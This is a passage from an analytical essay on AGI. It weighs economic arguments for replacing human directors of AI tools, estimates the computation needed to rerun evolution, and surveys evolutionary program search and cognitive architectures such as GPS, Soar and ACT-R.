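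His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, which applies when only some steps of a process get faster. If those steps took up a fraction p of the original time and become s times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Take a job of ten hours, in which tools work for nine hours and a person spends one hour directing and checking them. If the tools become ten times as fast, their nine hours shrink to 54 minutes and the job takes 1.9 hours. However fast they get, it can never take less than the person's one hour. Now suppose a machine could do the directing and checking in six minutes:

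| Speed of the tools | Total time with the person | Person's share of the time | Total time with the machine | Speed-up from replacing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 hours | 10% | 9.1 hours | 1.1 times |
| 10 times as fast | 1.9 hours | 53% | 1 hour | 1.9 times |
| 100 times as fast | 1.09 hours | 92% | 0.19 hours | 5.7 times |

Replacing the person hardly speeds up the job with the original tools, but makes it nearly six times as fast when the tools are a hundred times as fast. A company might then accept a machine that directs the work somewhat worse than the person did. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, where if a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed.

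People can also become a source of errors. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which each player uses a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Both examples show that removing the person can be worthwhile, but neither the trading program nor the chess program is general. A company that wants to replace someone who approves trades needs only a machine that approves trades. The argument gives a reason to attempt general intelligence only for jobs where the person has to deal with whatever comes up.

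Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models jobs of this kind. Each task consists of many small decisions, and some fraction of them are novel, meaning that the AI's prior knowledge doesn't cover them and a person has to judge. If 5 per cent of decisions are novel, a person has to make 50 of the decisions in a project with a thousand, and 500 in a project ten times as large. Faster tools don't reduce those numbers. Liang presents this as a limit on what AI can save, but it is also a reason to try to build a machine that could handle novelty, which would need something close to general intelligence.

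Drexler has a partial answer. He agrees that the need for fast reactions in markets and on battlefields can lead people to hand over tactical control to AI. But strategic decisions have higher stakes and less need for speed, and people can evaluate an AI's advice before they act on it. If a director spends an hour setting the goals for a year's work, replacing her saves almost nothing. This seems right for the highest-level decisions, but most directing and checking happens well below that level, where replacing people would save much more, as Gwern argues.

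Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a question. An agent that has learned when not to act can always behave like a tool, so in principle it should never do worse. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption but thinks the pressure to adopt agents will remain. If he is right, the practical incentives for building AGI agents are much stronger than Drexler thought in 2019.

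### Human likeness as the wrong goal

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson objects instead to the goal of imitating humans. Machines that do what workers do can replace them, and as more people are replaced, workers lose bargaining power, and eventually political influence, to whoever controls the machines. People's work becomes more valuable when machines help them do things they couldn't do before. Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation is too modest an aim. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had plenty of pottery and free time but no modern medicine.

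Brynjolfsson thinks technologists, businesses and governments all have too much incentive to replace workers, so he does not predict that people will avoid the trap. He points out that the United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital. If he is right about these incentives, they make an attempt at human-like AI more likely. His argument is stronger as a recommendation, though it counts against replacing people more than against generality. A general machine could do things that no person can, but its owners could still use it to replace workers.

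Some researchers doubt that human intelligence is general enough to be worth copying. According to a blog note on *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), a paper by Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues, human intelligence is itself specific, so defining AGI as a replica of it does not describe anything general. Chollet similarly conceded that human generality has limits. This is a fair objection to the name "AGI", but someone who wants to replicate human abilities may be content with a machine that has the same limits.

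Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as the goal of a whole field. They argue that researchers use the term as if they agreed on its meaning, which hides disagreement about what they want. An experiment that claims progress towards something so vague is hard to refute. A definition can also contain an unstated choice of values, as when OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. And a promise of generality lets developers postpone decisions about what a system is for, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "generality debt" by analogy with the extra work programmers create for themselves by taking shortcuts.

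The paper recommends that researchers pursue several specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. If they want one unifying goal, it suggests supporting and benefiting human beings, though that is nearly as vague as AGI. Wang gives a better reply on the scientific point, arguing that if general ability doesn't emerge from a collection of problem-specific solutions, some researchers have to aim at it directly. They can do so with a precise definition such as Chollet's.

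Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recall that the field neglected deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, for decades for reasons that proved misguided, while industry committed fully to expert systems, whose rules people wrote by hand. This history is a good reason not to let one goal crowd out the rest, but it is an equally good reason not to drive out the people who work on AGI. Their paper would also have little purpose if nobody were pursuing AGI, which several companies now openly name as their aim.

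### Whether a collection of services would count

If Drexler's original forecast came true, people could get any intellectual task done by a set of services, none of which was general. Drexler thinks an ability to develop and coordinate general services amounts to general intelligence by any behavioural definition. Wang would disagree if the services were only bundled together. For any job, he says, someone can make a tool that works better than bare hands, but nobody can replace hands by tying all the tools together. He thinks an intelligent system needs a core that chooses among its tools and deals with a problem itself when no tool fits.

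A fixed collection of tools would fail Wang's test because it couldn't handle a new kind of problem. Drexler's services include making new tools, so his collection might pass. If people have to work out what kind of tool to make for a problem nobody foresaw, natural intelligence is still doing the general part of the work. If the services can work this out without people, the collection has replicated the function of natural intelligence. Replication by function allows any means, so it doesn't matter that no single component is general or that the whole has no goals of its own.

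Such a collection of services could score high on Legg and Hutter's formula, since services behind one interface can count as a single agent. It would score lower under Chollet's definition if it needed far more examples than a person to develop each new service.

Machines could replicate natural intelligence without anyone aiming at general intelligence, just as natural selection produced it without a goal. Thousands of companies could each automate a narrow task, including the narrow tasks involved in making software, and the combined result could be general even if each company only wanted a cheaper product. The prediction that no one will seriously try would then be correct, but natural intelligence would be replicated anyway.

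## How much of evolution's search would have to be repeated

Natural selection produced intelligence without aiming for it, by acting on a planet full of animals for hundreds of millions of years. Anyone who wants to replicate intelligence by rerunning that process has to estimate how much of it a computer would need to repeat. The published estimates assume that a second run would succeed. If intelligence evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck, an engineer would have to simulate many planets, which would take correspondingly more computation.

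### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom start their estimate at the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. Testing the variants is usually the part of a genetic algorithm that takes the most computation, and testing a brain means running it, so they count neurons instead of animals. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, insects have 10^24 neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total. Before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each, so they had about a millionth as many neurons as insects.

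They then suppose that an engineer wants to get through a billion years of evolution in one year, so the simulation has to run 10^9 times faster than life. If simulating one neuron in real time takes c FLOP/s, the computer needs

$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times c = 10^{34}\,c \ \text{FLOP/s}$$

The value of c depends on how much detail the simulation includes.

| Model of the neuron | c, in FLOP/s | Computer needed, in FLOP/s |
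|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Realistic electrical model (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Electrical model with many compartments per neuron | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a slip, since the least demanding model they list gives 10^34. Getting 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, or one operation every 17 minutes.

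The corrected figure of 10^34 FLOP/s fits better with their conclusion that another century of growth in computing would not be enough. The fastest computer when they wrote managed 10^16 FLOP/s, and they estimated that computing power grew tenfold every 6.7 years. A century of that growth, a factor of about 10^15, would bring the fastest machine to about 10^31 FLOP/s, which is just enough for the lower limit they printed but a thousand times too slow for the corrected figure.

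Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate for the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, and an "anchor" is a biological quantity that might indicate how much computation it would take to train such a system. She used nematodes, tiny worms of which perhaps 10^21 are alive at once, as the typical ancestor. One well-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, so she allowed each worm 10^4 FLOP/s. Together the worms perform 10^25 FLOP every second. Nervous systems have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds, which makes the total

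$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Cotra's figure is a total amount of computation, but Shulman and Bostrom's figures are rates that a computer must sustain for a year. Multiplying by the roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year turns their corrected range into 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The low end is close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement is partly luck, because they counted mostly insects whereas she counted worms. The estimated number of nematodes alone could be too high or too low by a factor of ten. Cotra said she spent less time on this estimate than on any of her others.

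Both estimates cover only nervous systems. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that a simulation would have to compute the animals' surroundings too. Shulman and Bostrom agree that this could matter a great deal, since evolution took place in a physically realistic world that nobody had to compute. Simulating every particle would be infeasible, and robots evolving in the real world might need millions of years. But they doubt that closely copying nature is the best way to evolve intelligence, and AI programs already learn in very simple artificial worlds. They are probably right that most of the physics is dispensable. But nobody knows which features of the ancestral environment made general intelligence advantageous, so an engineer who simplified the world might remove one of them.

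### Brains, lifetimes and training runs

Running a finished brain takes far less computation than evolving one. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power. One method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Another scales up from parts, such as the retina, whose work computers can already approximate. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. He considered estimates between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10 per cent. He stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on this.

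In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer in Japan performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so if Carlsmith is right, hardware fast enough to run a human-level mind has existed for years. Memory and communication between chips might still be obstacles, and Carlsmith did not try to estimate how hard it would be to create the software. Training a neural network is one way to create it.

Cotra also calculated that a brain performs 10^24 FLOP while it learns, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds (about 32 years). The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. As the RAND Forecasting Initiative notes in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), companies often keep the exact amounts secret, so larger runs may exist.

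| Quantity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^24 |
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10^26 |
| All nervous systems in evolution (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| The same (Shulman and Bostrom, corrected) | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |

The largest known run therefore used about 500 times as much computation as a person's upbringing, but only as much as Cotra's worms perform in 50 seconds. According to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, a single site in Wisconsin should be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so that site would need more than a trillion years to perform 10^41 FLOP.

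Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate training runs would reach 10^41 FLOP in about twenty years, but the growth can't last that long. Current AI chips perform very roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so 10^41 operations would use as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth in about twenty thousand years. A rerun of evolution that needs the full 10^41 operations is infeasible for any group that now exists, and would probably remain so even if chips became a thousand times more efficient.

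### Whether the comparison means anything

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a dialogue in which he wrote both sides, that all such numbers are worthless for forecasting. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that evolution and engineers differ even more. In his view, people see that the energy forecast is absurd only because they know something about how brains and chips use energy.

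He adds that the evolutionary figure was bound to be too high. It was attractive because it was based on a way to get a mind without knowing how to design one. Researchers' knowledge mostly accumulates, so they were always likely to find a more efficient method, though almost nobody could have predicted which one.

This is a strong objection to using 10^41 FLOP as a best guess, but Cotra treated it mainly as an upper bound. She gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 per cent, and estimated a chance of about 90 per cent that this much computation or less would be enough, even with the methods of 2020. The wattage analogy is a weaker objection to an upper bound, because a method that worked once shows how much is enough, if we set aside luck and the environment.

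Cotra herself had evidence that engineers can use computation far more efficiently than evolution did. DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II using about 10^23 FLOP, which on her figures is less than a second's worth of evolution. If the two used computation equally well, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish, but it beat professional players. StarCraft is only one game, so the comparison doesn't show that general intelligence would take as little computation.

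Improvements in method have also come faster than she expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on her report, concludes that her main error was to assume that better algorithms would make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the true figure was nearer 200 per cent. It also observes that the sudden change of approach that Yudkowsky seemed to predict has not happened. Training has become much cheaper through many improvements to the same general approach. (The retrospective gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's own text has 10^41.)

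### Making the search smaller

An engineer would have to cut 10^41 FLOP by a factor of about 10^14 to match the largest known training run. The factor is about 10^25 if the estimate uses the most detailed neuron model in Shulman and Bostrom's list. They concluded that, for all anyone knew, a clever engineer might cut the computation by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25.

Part of the saving would come from selecting only for intelligence. Natural selection favors whatever helps animals reproduce, which is often a better immune system or a thicker shell. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal likely to be eaten within weeks gains little from being able to learn. Luck also decides much of who survives, so a slightly cleverer animal often dies anyway. An engineer could instead select using tests that measure only problem solving and get harder in small steps.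 Cotra adds that natural populations are as large as their food supply allows, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have already killed their bearers millions of times, which a program could stop trying.

Following gradients saves computation in a different way. Suppose that a network has N weights and that changing them by a small amount, represented by a step of length s, changes its error. The gradient g is the list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how the error responds to it. A step straight downhill reduces the error by s|g|, where |g| is the overall steepness. A step of the same length in a random direction typically changes the error by only

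$$\frac{s\,|g|}{\sqrt{N}}$$

and half of such steps make it worse. With a trillion weights, the square root of N is a million, so a random change does about a millionth as much good as the best one, even when it helps. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients, finds all trillion slopes for roughly the cost of running the network two more times.

The real advantage is smaller than this in some cases, because many of the trillion directions hardly matter and a population can combine improvements that different members found. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017) reported that random variation could match a standard gradient method on most of the Atari games tested, using three to ten times as much data. The networks were tiny by current standards. Gradients also help only where small changes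 to a design produce small changes in a score. They don't help an engineer choose which task to train on. Evolution had to find the learning rule and the layout of the brain as well as any inborn settings.

The third saving, learning from human records, is probably what has made LLMs affordable. A text about how to mend a pump records what somebody worked out, so a network that learns from it doesn't need to rediscover this by trial and error. But a machine trained this way depends on intelligence that had already evolved. Its success may show that the function of natural intelligence can be replicated, but it provides little evidence about whether the process that produced that intelligence can be.

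Some systems have learned without human records. AlphaGo Zero, another DeepMind program, learned Go from about five million games against itself and became stronger than any human player. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and it takes little computation to simulate. Nobody has an equally convenient test for general intelligence.

### The size of the genome

Another way to judge the search is by what it had to find. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the human genome is far too small to contain a wiring diagram of the brain. The genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole comes to 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and at least 10^14 synapses. To record which neuron a synapse leads to, one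 has to pick out one neuron in 10^11, which takes about 37 bits:

$$10^{14} \times \log_2 10^{11} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every letter described the brain. A nematode's genome, by contrast, can hold 200 million bits, far more than the 70,000 or so needed for the full wiring diagram of its 302 neurons and some 7,500 synapses.

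The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, such as which types of neuron connect to which others nearby. Experience and the chemistry of the embryo determine the details. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity a genomic bottleneck and suggests that it may have been useful, because rules short enough to fit have to describe general patterns instead of individual cases. He also stresses how much these rules make possible before any learning, such as a colt's ability to stand and walk within hours of birth.

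Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested the idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They trained a small network to generate the weights of a larger one, much as a genome generates a brain. The small network could hold several orders of magnitude less information than the weights it produced, yet the larger network, before any training of its own, often performed nearly as well as a fully trained one. The result shows that such a bottleneck can work on standard image and game tasks, but how far it extends beyond them remains open.

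The genome's size limits how much an engineer has to specify, which is encouraging for someone who wants to rerun evolution. The design that evolution found fits into less space than the weights of a typical LLM. But the size doesn't directly determine how long the search takes, and even a short design can be very hard to find. There are 2^6,000,000,000 possible genomes of human length, and evolution can have tried only a tiny fraction of them.

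Cotra gave a weight of 10 per cent to the idea that training costs depend on the genome's size. Her best evidence against it came from mice, whose genome is about as large as a human's. If the idea were right, a mouse-sized network that could pick up new video games as quickly as a person should have cost only about $2.25 million to train in 2020. Researchers had tried to build systems that learn this fast, but none had succeeded. She also pointed out that a network with so few adjustable numbers would have to use each one millions of times more intensively than the usual designs do. Nobody knew how to build such a network without first understanding how genes build brains.

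### Evolution inside a computer

Biologists and computer scientists have run evolution from scratch on a small scale for decades. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a virtual world in which short programs copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory. Some programs soon evolved into parasites that used other programs' copying instructions, and hosts then evolved resistance to them. But after a while nothing very new appeared.

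The best-known experiment used a later system called Avida. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), the biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues started each population with a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Each population could hold up to 3,600 programs, and copying errors served as mutations. Programs that could perform any of nine logical operations on numbers received extra running time, with larger rewards for harder operations. The hardest, called EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and reports where they agree. The shortest program the team could write by hand to perform EQU had 19 instructions, so the operation was very unlikely to arise all at once.

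EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The researchers then ran another 50 populations with the same rules, except that only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them. The programs had needed to evolve simpler operations first. Some of the mutations that later helped make EQU possible were harmful when they first appeared.

Avida supports the idea that a graded series of tests can make an otherwise hopeless search manageable. But people chose those tests and wrote the first self-copying program, and EQU is very far from general intelligence. The populations were also tiny compared with the 10^21 nematodes in Cotra's estimate. Once a program could perform all nine operations, it had little left to gain from further evolution.

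Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman predict that a simulated evolution of ordinary programs will eventually stop producing radically new things. The record so far mostly fits their prediction, but this is weak support, because a small population in a simple world would run out of novelty even if they were wrong. To test the prediction properly, someone would have to make the simulated world much richer and see whether the stagnation comes later or disappears.

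The computer scientist Jeff Clune has proposed automating that enrichment. In *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms, he argued that researchers who design the parts of an intelligent machine by hand may never find them all or work out how to fit them together. He recommended searching simultaneously over the layouts of neural networks, their learning rules, and the environments in which they learn. He cited evolution on Earth as proof that such a search can succeed, though that argument is open to the objection about selection effects. He expected the search to need a great deal of computation unless researchers found shortcuts.

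Clune and others had already built a small example of the third part. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer* (2019), by Wang, Lehman and colleagues, a program generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers, kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard, and moved walkers between courses. Some walkers learned to cross terrain that the same training method could not master when training started there, though none of the walkers did anything other than walk.

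In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues at Google tried to evolve learning rules. They started with empty programs, let mutations add or change basic mathematical operations, and scored each program by how well it learned to classify small images. Evolution rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, along with several tricks that people had invented to improve them. Good programs were extremely rare, perhaps one in 10^12 for some tasks. Evolution through blind variation can therefore find gradient descent, the method that has largely replaced it, at least when the building blocks are arithmetic and the tasks are simple enough to test thousands of programs a second.

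### Evolution with a trained model as the mutator

Since 2025, the most successful evolutionary systems have used an LLM instead of random mutation to propose changes to programs. They don't rerun evolution from scratch, because the LLM has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, keeps a collection of programs, uses Gemini models to try to improve promising ones, and tests each result automatically. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where repeated use of a method from 1969 takes 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.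 Results got worse when the team removed the evolutionary part or used only a smaller language model, so both selection and prior training contributed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), applies the method to the program that does the improving. This program is a coding agent, which combines an LLM with software that lets it read files, edit them and run tests. The agent rewrites its own software, and an archive keeps the new versions, including mediocre ones that may later lead to better ones. After 80 rounds, its score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on a second benchmark, Polyglot. The system improved less without the archive, or when the part that makes the changes stayed fixed. The LLM's weights never changed, however, so the system evolved better ways of using an intelligence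 it already had.

Its successors have mostly refined the selection. The *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, chooses parents by the record of their whole line of descendants, because an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (2025) found a new best arrangement of 26 circles in a square after trying only about 150 programs, far fewer than random mutation would need. *Hyperagents* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, lets the system rewrite its own procedure for proposing changes, and applies this to tasks outside programming, such as reviewing papers and designing rewards for simulated robots.

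*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar et al., 2026) came closer to the competition found in nature. It used an LLM to evolve programs for Core War, a 1980s game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer, and required each new champion to fight all the earlier ones. The champions gradually became better against human-written programs they had not faced before, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. This resembles convergent evolution in animals, but it may partly reflect the fact that every run used an LLM trained on the same human code.

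## Attempts to model the mind

Someone who knew how people think could skip evolution's search and write the method as a program. Cognitive scientists have been trying to do this since the 1950s. They aim at replication by mechanism, though most try to copy the steps of thought rather than the nerve cells that carry them out.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who both attended the Dartmouth workshop, thought that a psychologist who claims to explain how somebody solves a problem should produce a program that solves it in roughly the same steps. In *The Problems with Problem Solving*, Ohlsson (2012) calls this a spectacular advance. Rival schools of psychologists had argued for decades about whether the mind does more than store associations, but their theories were too vague to settle the matter. A theory had to be made precise before it could run as a program. To find out which steps people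 take, Newell and Simon asked them to think aloud while they worked on puzzles.

### The General Problem Solver

In 1957 Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw created the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they hoped would apply one method to any problem. The method, means-ends analysis, starts by comparing the present state with the goal. The program picks out an important difference, looks in a table for an action that reduces differences of that kind, and carries it out. If something prevents the action, the program makes removing the obstacle a subgoal and applies the same method to it.

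The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how this works. Three discs are stacked on peg A with the largest at the bottom, and the player must move them to peg C one at a time, never putting a disc on a smaller one. The most important difference from the goal is that the large disc is on the wrong peg, so the program selects moving it to C. The other two discs are in the way, so the medium disc has to go to B, and before that the small one has to go to C. Once the medium disc is on B, the small disc blocks C, so it moves onto the medium one, and the large disc can then go to C. The small disc moves to A, the medium one to C and the small one to C, for seven moves in all.

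GPS solved several kinds of formal puzzle this way. According to O'Reilly's *GPS*, Simon announced that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn and create".

The method did not scale because it depended on the table. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are 10^20 sequences of twenty actions, and GPS could avoid searching most of them only when the table pointed to a useful action. Programmers had to write a new table for each type of problem, so much of GPS's generality came from them. Ohlsson points out that the need for a table undermines GPS as a theory of how people solve unfamiliar problems, since they cannot have learned a table for problems they have never encountered.

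People also didn't always think like GPS. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Halfway through the solution, two people have to return to the starting bank, which increases the difference from the goal. The psychologist James Greeno found in 1974 that people solved this puzzle in short runs of forward moves, without building a stack of subgoals. On other tasks, they reasoned by analogy or used other strategies.

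Newell and Simon could write a program to match one person's strategy on one puzzle. But this took a lot of work, and Ohlsson notes that their analysis of a single 20-minute recording filled 95 pages. The next person often used a completely different strategy, and strategies can't be averaged the way reaction times can. Newell and Simon eventually looked for generality in the machinery that runs all the strategies, which researchers call a cognitive architecture.

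### Soar and ACT-R

Newell spent the last decade of his life on an architecture called Soar, as the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997) relates. Soar holds a description of the current situation in a working memory and compares it with a large set of rules of the form "if this is so, consider doing that". It selects one action per cycle. When the rules do not determine a choice, it works on the choice as a separate problem and stores the result as a new rule, a form of learning called chunking. The other leading architecture is John Anderson's ACT-R, which also runs on rules but adds numbers that determine how quickly it can retrieve a memory. The basic activation of a fact depends on the times t since each of its earlier uses:

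$$B = \ln \sum_{j} t_j^{-d}$$

With the usual value of d, 0.5, a use four times as long ago counts half as much. A fact used twice, four hours ago, is therefore about as easy to retrieve as a fact used once, one hour ago.

Such formulas let researchers predict how long people will take and what mistakes they will make. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes further tests that compare ACT-R models with brain scans, as in Anderson's work on algebra. Once researchers have assigned parts of the model to brain regions, the model predicts how the timing and size of each region's response will differ between conditions. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) counts more than 700 articles related to ACT-R.

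*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) explains that the two architectures have similar structures but different purposes. Anderson's group wanted to model human behaviour, and Soar's developers wanted to build general AI agents. Neither architecture has become a general intelligence, largely because each provides the machinery for using knowledge but not the knowledge itself. In most ACT-R models, a researcher writes the rules for the task, just as researchers had to supply GPS's table. People somehow acquire such rules themselves, often within minutes.

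### What a player brings to a new game

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) tries to explain human learning, largely through what infants understand before they learn any particular skill. Infants understand that objects are solid and keep existing when out of sight (intuitive physics), and that other people have goals and beliefs (intuitive psychology). A child who watches an expert play a new video game can therefore infer which objects are good and which are dangerous. The paper does not claim that all of this understanding is inborn. Its account only requires that the understanding be present early enough to help with later learning.

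They also argue that people learn by building causal models, which represent how something came about as well as what tends to occur together. A person who learns a new letter from one example can recognise it in someone else's handwriting, break it into pen strokes, and invent other letters in the same style. The standard collection for training machines to read handwritten digits has 6,000 examples of each digit. People can learn from one example partly because they build new concepts from familiar parts, and partly because they have learned how to learn. After seeing hundreds of letters, for example, they know how letters usually vary.

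Lake and colleagues illustrated the difference with Frostbite, a 1983 video game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind had trained a neural network called DQN to play 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It reached human level on 29 of them but did badly at Frostbite, which requires planning several steps ahead. DeepMind's professional player had practised for about two hours. Two of the paper's authors watched an expert on video for two minutes and then tried the game themselves.

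| Player | Practice at Frostbite | Score compared with the professional's |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | about 2 hours | 100% |
| Two of the authors | 15 to 20 minutes | 155% and 180% |
| DQN | 924 hours | under 10% |
| An improved DQN | 2 hours | under 3.5% |
| The same improved DQN | 231 hours | 46% |
| BBF (2023) | about 2 hours | 55% |

The authors' scores come from single sessions, while the professional's is an average over thirty, so the authors were not necessarily better players. Still, they learned hundreds of times faster than DQN. They could also have switched immediately to a new goal, such as scoring as little as possible or touching every ice floe exactly once, while DQN would have needed retraining.

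One of the paper's reviewers objected that the comparison was unfair because people bring years of experience to the game, whereas DQN started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured the effect of such experience by redrawing a simple game so that its ladders, spikes and other objects no longer looked familiar. People needed about two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty when all the familiar cues were gone. Much of people's speed at such games therefore comes from prior knowledge, which a machine could in principle acquire too.

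### Later game players

The gap has shrunk since then, at first through more training. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard set. It needed 390 million frames of each game, or about 1,800 hours, which was even more than DQN needed.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) is better evidence. Its agent, BBF, had about two hours of play per game, roughly as much as the professional, and outscored the professional on 12 of 26 games. On Frostbite it reached 55 per cent of the professional's score, whereas the improved DQN hardly beat random play after two hours. BBF has no intuitive physics or psychology built in. It uses a larger network and trains many times on each stored piece of experience. Lake and colleagues were right about the size of the gap in 2016, but better use of the same amount of data has closed more of that gap than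 their argument might suggest.

Other researchers built the missing ingredients in. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Pedro Tsividis and colleagues, including Tenenbaum and Gershman from the 2016 paper, presented an agent called EMPA. It begins with the assumption that a game contains objects, some of which move or pursue goals, and that things happen when they touch. A theory of the game is then a short program that specifies what each kind of object does. EMPA scores each theory by

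$$P(\text{theory} \mid \text{observations}) \propto P(\text{observations} \mid \text{theory})\, P(\text{theory})$$

so a theory gains support if it was plausible beforehand and predicted what happened. EMPA also explores deliberately, steering towards objects whose effects it does not yet know. When it has a good theory, it simulates possible moves inside it and picks a plan that wins. On 90 simple games it learned about as fast as people did, within minutes of play.

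This is probably the closest a machine's learning has come to a person's in such a rich setting, but the setting suited EMPA very well. It received a list of the objects on the screen, so it did not have to find them among the pixels. The games were also written in the same special-purpose language as its theories, so it could always express the correct theory, which is not guaranteed for a person in a new situation.

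*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) removed part of this restriction. Its agent, TheoryCoder, uses an LLM to write the theory as an ordinary program and revises the program when its predictions fail. It plans with abstract concepts before working out individual moves. The researchers tested it on Baba Is You, a puzzle game whose rules are blocks the player can push around. People had to supply the first version's abstract concepts. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) describes a successor that builds its own library of them and reuses them in new games. According to its developers, it learns faster than other LLM-based agents and uses far fewer tokens, the pieces of text that such models process.

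These agents are based on a theory of how children learn. Like the agents, children seem to form theories of the world and revise them by trying things out. But TheoryCoder relies on an LLM trained on far more text than any child has read, so it does not show how a learner could form its first theories from only the experience a child has.

### Learning from as little as a child

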